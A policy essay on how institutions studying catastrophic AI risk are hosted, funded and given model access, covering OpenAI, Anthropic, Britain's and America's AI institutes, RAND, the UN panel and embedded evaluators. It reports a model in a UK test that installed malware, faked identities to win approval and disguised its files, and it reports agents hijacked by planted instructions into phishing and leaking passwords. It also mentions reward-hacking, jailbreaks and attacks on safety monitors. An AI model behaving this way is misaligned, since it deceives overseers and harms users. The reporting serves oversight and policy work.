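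OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. The company had promised it a fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had never delivered the promised fifth. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time.

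Leike, who had once worked at FHI, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so his expertise wasn't lost when his team closed. But he no longer had the access and computing power that OpenAI had provided.

In March 2026, Anthropic brought its research teams on AI's dangers, social effects and economic effects together in the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The institute can use information that only a developer has, and it has a public role that an ordinary research team lacks. But it is part of Anthropic, so the company's leaders can change its work or close it. It is also too new for anyone to know what would happen if its findings threatened a major release.

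An AI company's leaders may listen to its own researchers more readily than to outsiders, because they share an employer and can talk before a decision becomes public. But because the researchers work for the company, regulators should hesitate to rely on their reassurances.

Some people work across several hosts. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), speaking only for himself, argued that developers should probably slow down now. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on a committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. He previously led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. His position gives him unusual knowledge and reach, but anyone judging the non-profit's independence has to consider its leader's other jobs.

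### Signs of a failing host

FHI's administrative problems became serious while its research was still going well, so a funder who looks only at publications may notice such trouble too late. A funder can also ask how long an approved grant takes to reach the researchers and how much of the last one remains unspent. A large unspent balance can mean that the donor gave too much, but at FHI money also went unspent because the institute couldn't hire the people it wanted.

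Other warning signs for a funder are that the host won't let the institute control its own website, that whole teams leave to do the same work elsewhere, or that only the director may deal with the host. During Bostrom's suspension, the university wouldn't discuss FHI's future with his staff because it regarded that as a matter for him as director, even though it had barred him from FHI business.

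The clearest warning sign in a company is that managers promise safety researchers computing power or staff and don't deliver them. A funder or regulator can ask how much was delivered each quarter, as well as how much was promised. Another sign is that the researchers hear about a release too late to test the model properly. A non-profit faces a similar danger if it depends on a single donor, who could end the work by not renewing one grant.

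Founders can prepare for a breakdown in relations with their host by asking it to agree in writing how much notice it will give before a hiring freeze or closure, who will settle disputes, and whether staff may take the institute's name, data and unspent grants to a new home. The donors would have to agree too. FHI's senior staff discussed a move only after relations with Oxford had become very bad, and some didn't want to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

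### Matching the host to the question

A university suits questions that may take ten years and need several disciplines, such as whether survivors could rebuild after a collapse or how to reason about events that have never happened. Sandberg advises that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum, so a donor with £10 million might do better to fund eight people for ten years than 40 for two. The group should be in a department that recognises its subject and, ideally, do some teaching.

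An independent non-profit is better when the work is urgent or controversial, or when it ends in a recommendation to stop building something. It also suits practical advice for officials, if the organisation hires people who know how officials make decisions. An organisation of RAND's size can do this more easily than a new one, but its government customers may influence what it studies.

Researchers need a company's models and records to answer some questions, such as whether a new training method makes a model more likely to hide its goals. The company's researchers will often have to do the first experiments. An outside team should then repeat the most important ones, with the same access and a right to publish that the company can't withdraw. A university or non-profit that accepts access without that right gives up some of the independence that made it worth involving.

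## Government institutes and international panels

A legislature can order a public body to study worst-case outcomes, and the order stays in force when donors lose interest. Staff with security clearance can also use material that universities and non-profits never have access to. For example, testing whether an AI model gives sound advice on building a nuclear weapon requires knowing what sound advice would be, which governments keep secret. Public researchers are also close to the people who can act on their findings. In August 2025 Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, became the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a senior post in charge of AI at its parent ministry.

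A government institute's closeness to politicians makes it easy for them to interfere. A new minister can change the institute's name, subject or budget, and may not want it to publish something that embarrasses an ally or a large investor. In international bodies where many governments must accept a text, each can strike out the sentences it dislikes, and what remains may be too vague to act on.

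### The 2022 act as a model mandate

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, is a useful model because it covers both studying catastrophes and planning for them. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment with senior officials from across the government. The first report was due within a year, and another is due every ten years.

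Under the act, each report must include experts' estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and extinction over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The department must also list possible threats, including very unlikely ones, explain what limits its ability to assess them, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. It must consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies", a phrase that includes AI.

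The department must also add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions work well for AI catastrophes because they don't depend on the cause. A planner can work out how to deliver water without knowing whether a rogue AI system or a hostile state shut down the pumps.

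Within a year of the annex, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy. Within a year of the exercise, the department must report to Congress on how it went. But the act sets no date for the annex itself, so the department could put off all three steps indefinitely without missing a deadline.

The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), introduced in June of that year, was stricter. It would have given the president a year to produce the strategy and another 90 days to issue a plan for carrying it out, created a permanent committee of agencies, and required a review of early-warning systems. Congress dropped all of these provisions from the final law, which gives the secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

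The ten-year cycle of the American assessments is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too slow for AI. In December 2025 Britain's institute reported that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The pace may not last, but if it did, the length would double 15 times between assessments, increasing about 33,000-fold.

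A better law might require new assessments when specific events occur. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, Andrew Reddie and two colleagues propose that the government track a few early-warning indicators, such as how long AI systems can work unaided and how much they contribute to AI research, and tie them to decision points. Congress could require a new assessment within 90 days of an indicator passing a set level. Someone would have to choose that level in advance, and officials would still need enough technical skill to tell when a system had reached it.

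### RAND's assessment of AI

The department gave the first assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) examined six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Two of its authors, Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, were responsible for assessing AI. The study came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the act's deadline.

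Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. They thought the risk from AI was too uncertain to tell how much it was changing. They reported that an object about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly every 10 million years, and that the largest volcanic eruptions occur about every 15,000 years. For AI, they offered no estimate of their own, but cited surveys in which the median researcher gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome.

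The researchers were reluctant to use probabilities because the evidence on several of the hazards is sparse, and they doubted that expert elicitation could make up for this when a risk is very new or poorly understood. They also thought that ranking the hazards by probability would hide more than it showed, because one figure might come from the orbits of asteroids and another from opinion. This is reasonable scientifically, but Congress had put expert estimates of the total risk first on its list. A legislature that wants numbers should expect some researchers to decline to give them, and could ask instead for a range and an account of what would change it.

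Most of the chapter on AI describes how harm could happen. Unlike an asteroid or a bomb, AI has no physical force of its own, so Willis and colleagues treated it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. It might give attackers information they lack, or pursue a goal that its designers specified badly. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grab. An AI system can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, be deliberately manipulated, or make mistakes that nobody notices until people already depend on it.

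They applied this to nuclear war, where they considered it least likely that an AI system would cause a detonation no human intended. They thought it much more likely that a leader would order retaliation after software falsely detected incoming enemy missiles. A government might also start a war deliberately because it trusted its sensors and AI to find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons in one strike. For pandemics, they noted that AI could help design a dangerous molecule but that the attacker would still have to make it.

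In the report's best-known claim about AI, Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover "could occur in the next 30 years". The support is weak. The footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models' abilities emerge suddenly, neither of which can settle what AI will be able to do in 2054. The same chapter describes the risk from AI as deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Analysts in that position can fairly say they have seen no good evidence that a takeover could occur, but this isn't evidence that one is impossible. The assessment also predates the break-in at Hugging Face, though that fell far short of a takeover.

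Willis and colleagues listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to roll back a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But they considered recovery planning "not applicable" to AI because nobody could predict how a disaster would unfold. The act's planning assumptions show why this conclusion is too broad, since hospitals need backup power regardless of what caused a blackout.

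### Which duties the government has carried out

Pielke treats RAND's study as the department's first assessment under the act, but Willis and colleagues note that their results don't necessarily reflect the department's opinion. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026), an unsigned reference page, claims that the department had published no comprehensive report by April 2026 and that some of its work is classified or restricted. The page is weak evidence. It also doesn't mention RAND's study, so the disagreement may be over what counts as the official report.

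It is even less clear what happened to the planning duties. There is no public sign that the department has added the annexes, and the deadline for the exercise doesn't start until they are added. So far the act shows that a legislature can obtain an assessment, though a late one, but not that an assessment leads to plans. Anyone copying the act should set a date for every step and have an outside auditor report which steps officials have missed.

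### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 his successor's government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That year the institute reported a budget of £66 million and had more than 100 technical staff. The budget is large for a public body of its kind, but less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to give away in 2026.

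Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in autumn 2025. The publication Transformer expected his appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence services. Closer ties should help it study attacks by hostile states. Gradual disempowerment fits less easily into a security agency's work, and an outside reviewer could check whether the institute still studies it.

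Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains that the institute tests models but can't approve or ban them. Its researchers often remove restrictions that a public version would have, set the model difficult tasks, and tell the developer what they find. The institute's first public report on trends, in December 2025, found that people could still get around the safeguards on every model it had tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general method for doing so had risen roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

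The same report described early signs of abilities linked to autonomy. These signs appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model showed harmful behaviour spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

By the summer of 2026 the institute had seen such behaviour in a test of Anthropic's Mythos model. Eastern Eye reports that the system tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. The institute said it had never seen risks involving autonomy and deception appear so clearly without explicit prompting.

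This bears directly on loss of control, because a system that hides its actions and manipulates its supervisors undermines oversight. One test can show that a model is capable of something, but not how often the model would do it in ordinary use. The institute's main contribution was its earlier comparable tests, which allowed its staff to recognise the behaviour as new.

### Who decides what Britain may test

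Companies give the institute their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 this arrangement looked fragile. According to news reports, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The reports relied on two people Politico granted anonymity, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute did confirm in a letter that Anthropic had not given anyone outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

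On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all the models, and he had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. He warned that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

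A foreign government may therefore be able to interrupt the institute's work without changing any British law. An interruption would matter most just before a release, when a warning could still change what the company does. If American officials keep a model from British testers until the week before its launch, the testers may have time to confirm a danger they already suspected but not to find an unexpected one.

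Narayan also promised more protection against AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A legal right to test models would address part of her complaint. It would work best on companies that want to sell in Britain, and a company could respond by not releasing its model there.

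### The American center and New York

The US government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency responsible for measurement standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its work on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and added the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered a burden on American companies.

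The American center began as a much smaller body than the British one. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. It has relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Yet the reported request to withhold models from Britain suggests that an American administration can influence testing without formal power, because companies have many other reasons to stay on good terms with it. Reddie and his colleagues want the center to take charge of more tasks, including model security and incident reporting, which would require more money and staff.

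An evaluation the center published in September 2025 of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shows both the value and the risk of political direction. The center gave AI agents ordinary jobs in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. This matters for worst cases because an attacker who can hijack an agent may also gain control of the systems it is connected to.

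The evaluation also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is a legitimate concern for the US government but has little to do with catastrophe. An administration can easily welcome a study that finds fault with a rival's products. An equally detailed and critical study of a leading American model would be better evidence that the center can publish findings its government dislikes.

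New York's AI safety centre dates only from November 2026, so it has no results to judge. The state has a legal power that the two national institutes lack. Under the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, large frontier developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. An office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish yearly reports. Access to the incident records would be better for researchers than access that developers grant voluntarily, though the records would describe failures only after they happened. A funder considering work with the centre should ask whether its staff may see the incident records.

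### The international report, the UN panel and the network

Governments at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute provides its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. An advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development commented on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided the final content.

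The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for its 40 places, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). The General Assembly appointed the secretary-general's proposed members in February 2026, though the United States voted against the appointments. Members serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

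The panel released a preliminary report on 6 July 2026, about five months after its appointment. Shein reports that it found AI's abilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' capacity to adapt, and that nobody could currently guarantee that the technology wouldn't cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is a weak finding by itself, because even trivial actions carry no such guarantee. Officials would learn more from an account of which disasters are plausible and what would make them more likely. The finding about governments is more useful, because a later report could show whether they have started to catch up.

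The national institutes test models, which neither of these bodies does. In November 2024, ten governments and blocs formed a network of the institutes in San Francisco. They first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes also dropped "safety" from their names.

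Members of the network can compare methods and repeat each other's tests. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that Britain would use the institutes' July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models. In May the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research and information on what frontier models can do, and may exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Such agreements let smaller institutes build on tests they couldn't afford to develop alone, but the agreements can't give an institute access to a model that its developer has kept inside another country.

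### Comparison with the climate panel

People who want an authoritative international body on AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Governments take part in nearly every stage of its work.

First, the governments agree on a report's outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses among them. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment. Finally, government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They accept the long underlying chapters without going through them line by line.

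| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | The chair and his team | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | A bureau elected by governments, from nominations |
| Role of governments in review | Their nominees comment on drafts | The founding resolution requires none | They comment on drafts alongside outside experts |
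| Government approval of the text | No | No | Yes, line by line for the summary |
| Pace | About once a year, with shorter updates | Yearly | A full set of reports every five to eight years |

The IPCC's procedure makes its conclusions hard for governments to disown. In 2021 their delegates approved a summary stating that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet. An official who later disputed this would be contradicting a statement their own government had accepted. The conclusions of the two AI bodies are easier to disown. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, opposed the appointment of the UN panel, and a government that dislikes Bengio's conclusions can say that it never agreed to them.

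However, requiring consensus lets governments remove material they dislike. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, complained that government delegates had removed about three-quarters of his section of the summary because it touched on their negotiating positions. The material stayed in the full chapter, but few ministers read full chapters. Governments would have many similar reasons to cut text from a summary on AI. Delegates from a country with a large AI company might object to a sentence about that company's model, and military powers might object to one about automated weapons.

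The procedure is also slow. For the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments. The report came out in August and covered only research accepted for publication by the end of January. A half-year gap matters little in atmospheric physics, but an AI company may release two new models in that time.

Bengio's team finished the first full edition of its report in early December 2024, for publication at the end of January. Before Christmas, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult reasoning problems. Bengio added a note explaining that the risks might be greater than the main text implied. Under the IPCC's rules, a chair couldn't have added such a note to an approved summary without going back to the governments. Bengio's team also published two short updates between editions, in October and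 November 2025.

The choice of chair is very important because no outside body has to approve the text. Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement, so a sceptic could suspect that he and the writers he leads take worst cases too seriously. The UN panel divides that power among 40 people from many countries, so it may give more attention to places that use AI without building it. But members with different priorities may settle for statements that none of them objects to, even without governments taking part.

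The two AI bodies could work faster and gain political weight by separating scientific publication from government approval. The scientists would publish their findings as soon as they were ready, under their own names. Governments would have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to accept each main finding or publicly explain why they didn't. A government could still reject a finding but couldn't remove it, and readers would know which governments had objected.

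## Rules for funding, access and publication

An institution that studies worst-case AI outcomes needs written rules on who may fund it, what its researchers may see inside AI companies, and who can stop them from publishing. Its founders should settle these rules before the first grant arrives, because donors and companies will accept strict rules more readily when they don't yet know whom the findings will embarrass.

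### Whether Anthropic's leaders fund the field

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Five days later, the Center for AI Safety claimed in *AISN #86* that the company's leadership had built most of the AI safety field and was "roughly its sole funder". The center argued that this discourages researchers from criticising Anthropic, because they fear losing grants or jobs.

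Grant data don't support the literal claim. In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied 62 per cent (by its own figures) or 72 per cent (by Manifund's) of the money given by the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, neither of whom runs Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, by itbb, gives a lower estimate, crediting the same source with about 336 million dollars since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding. That estimate is probably out of date, because Coefficient says it committed more than that in 2025 alone.

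The field depends heavily on one funder, which has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that he and Tuna moved up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic into a non-profit. At the listing price, 0.8 per cent would be worth 12 billion dollars. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient.

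In September, Moskovitz and Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, had answered a related charge from a blogger, Kevin Bass. He alleged that the Anthropic stake indirectly paid for METR, a non-profit that tests Anthropic's models, and Protos repeated the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Berger said they hadn't literally gone to Coefficient. These replies address personal enrichment but not influence, since a foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

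The center's claim could also become more accurate. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their equity, and the listing valued the company at about 1.5 trillion dollars. Each 1 per cent of the company they gave away would be worth about 15 billion dollars, about eight times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Nobody knows how much of the donated money will go to AI safety, or when. The company already gives money to influence policy, and reports donating 40 million dollars to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

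The Center for AI Safety isn't a neutral accuser. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the center organised a statement against Anthropic the day before the listing, and that the signatories included a co-founder of xAI, a rival developer. The center's president also came from xAI. More than 1,000 people signed, so many are willing to criticise Anthropic in public, but the center's claim is about those who need the grants. An outsider could test that claim by comparing what grant recipients publish about Anthropic with what equally expert researchers publish with other funding.

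### A narrow group of researchers

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built its own values into the study of existential risk. They called this outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines hope that technology will transform humanity with a moral theory that gives great weight to people who might live in the far future.

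These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. If existential risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, someone has to define that potential. A peaceful world that never settled other planets could be a disaster by one definition and a success by another. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out without committing to one theory of why that would be bad. They also wanted the public to have more say in which risks to run.

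Cremer wrote in a forum post at the time that senior scholars had privately told the pair they feared criticism of the field's leading figures would cost them funding. This is one side's account, but it describes the same fear as the 2026 charge. Anthropic was then less than a year old, so its wealth can't have been the original cause of that fear.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism would still apply to an institute with twenty donors if they all shared the same outlook. A founder could let people from outside the field, such as disaster planners or a panel of ordinary citizens, decide how to spend part of the research budget. This would achieve little if the institute's director chose which projects they could fund.

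### Protecting an institute from its donors

An institute with several donors can survive losing one, provided that the donors decide independently. If five donors each pay a fifth of the budget but three follow the same adviser's recommendations, the institute could lose 60 per cent of its income if that adviser changes its mind. It should therefore treat donors who share an adviser or a fortune as one donor, and limit their combined contribution. As long as one funder supplies most of the field's money, a new institute might have to stay small to comply with this limit.

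An endowment gives an institute more freedom. An institute that spends 6 million dollars a year needs about 150 million for its endowment to last, if it can safely spend 4 per cent of it annually. If the endowment consists of Anthropic shares, publishing a finding that lowers their price by a tenth would cost the institute 15 million dollars, or two and a half years' budget. The institute could avoid this conflict by selling the shares promptly and investing the proceeds widely. An endowment also gives donors less power over an institute that has become complacent, so the institute would need regular outside reviews.

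Published contracts let outsiders check whether a donor may choose staff, see drafts or delay a report, but they may not reveal less formal dependence. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for assessing the risks of companies' models, but that companies provide access and tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and other customers pay for them. An institute could publish the market value of the tokens it receives alongside its contracts, but access has no market price, and an evaluator may fear losing it more than losing a grant.

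The Health Effects Institute in Boston shows how an industry can pay for research without controlling it. The US Environmental Protection Agency and car manufacturers set it up in 1980, after long disputes over the health effects of exhaust fumes. They share its core costs equally, but neither chooses the studies. One committee selects the research and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not its sponsors like them.

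The Health Effects Institute is best known for its work on two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups questioned the findings and wanted the data, but the researchers had promised to keep participants' health records confidential. The institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the records, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, even though carmakers supplied half of the institute's core funding. An AI institute could examine a company's confidential training records in a similar way.

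AI companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, with a government matching the total. The fund would be at risk if either side stopped paying. Carmakers had a strong reason to take part in a similar fund, because a regulator could limit their products' emissions and both sides needed research that would survive a challenge. No US federal agency has comparable power over frontier models, so an AI company that disliked a finding could leave the fund with few consequences. Asking for five years' money in advance would reduce this risk, though some companies might refuse to join.

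### What outside evaluators may see

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The negotiations that followed were difficult, and according to a Reuters report in NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

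Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company computers, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. It also described two lower tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less than METR but may publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the bottom tier and that METR is the only evaluator in the top one.

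A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of the three, Apollo Research, will test whether models covertly work against their developers. Its agreement has the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records that bear on four agreed claims |
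| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the excluded material | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Company's power over reports | No veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
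| Evaluators' right to discuss redactions | They may say publicly whether the redactions were justified | They may explain how the redactions affect their conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless Apollo establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues switched off a safety monitor for a week. If Apollo can't find the records and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined to confirm it and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true and damaging account out of the report.

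The other agreements are narrower. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

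Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, had been the technical contact for two outside teams investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said that Altman had overpromised in September and that the company wanted to quietly walk the promise back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

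These agreements don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer, but six people can't read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A public body or a pooled fund could remove that reason by choosing the evaluators and deciding when to replace them.

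### What the evaluators can add

Outside evaluators have already found problems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had found others in Anthropic's system in March. A company can fix such weaknesses, and a later test can show whether the fixes worked.

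Readers have a harder time judging an evaluator's opinion about a whole company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, notes that the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR saw some of that evidence but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, so readers have to trust both organisations on that point. A later agreement could ask the evaluator to judge each omission, as METR may now do publicly for redactions at Anthropic.

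An evaluator with deep access to several companies could leak one company's methods to another or have them stolen. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to material that only a small group may see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A small institute should budget for security before it asks for a company's confidential information.

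METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A new institute could insist on the same terms, plus the right to list every request the company refused. It should be willing to turn down access if a company rejects these terms, because its researchers can still study released models, and readers won't mistake that work for an inspection of the company.

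### When publishing could do harm

Some true findings are dangerous to spread. Bostrom distinguished several kinds of these information hazards in a 2011 paper. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genome of a deadly virus, and so can a general idea, even without the details. A warning can also be hazardous if it draws attention to a danger that was public but that few had noticed.

Research on worst-case AI outcomes may produce both hazardous data and hazardous ideas. A prompt that reliably makes a model give useful advice on weapons is hazardous data, and researchers can usually leave it out of a report and still say that the safeguards failed. Hazardous ideas are harder to withhold. A scenario in which AI agents secretly cooperate, for example, has to describe roughly how they would do it, and an institute that removed every hazardous idea from its scenarios would have little left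 to publish.

When to publish a weakness also depends on whether anyone can fix it. If a company runs a model on its own computers, researchers can report the weakness privately and publish after the company has had time to repair it. If people have already downloaded the model, nobody can repair every copy, and publishing a working attack would help attackers for as long as unrepaired copies remain in use.

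Several teams may discover the same thing, and the least cautious of them can decide for all the others. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten teams each find a result that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, publishes if it does, and decides without consulting the others. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. So:

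P(at least one team publishes) = 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If 10 teams each make the right decision 95 per cent of the time, there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one mistakenly publishes the result. With 20 teams, the chance is 64 per cent. These figures assume that the teams' mistakes are independent. If all the teams made the same mistake because they had read the same misleading paper, the chance would be only 5 per cent. Real teams share some sources and habits, so the true chance would normally lie between 5 per cent and the figure for independent mistakes.

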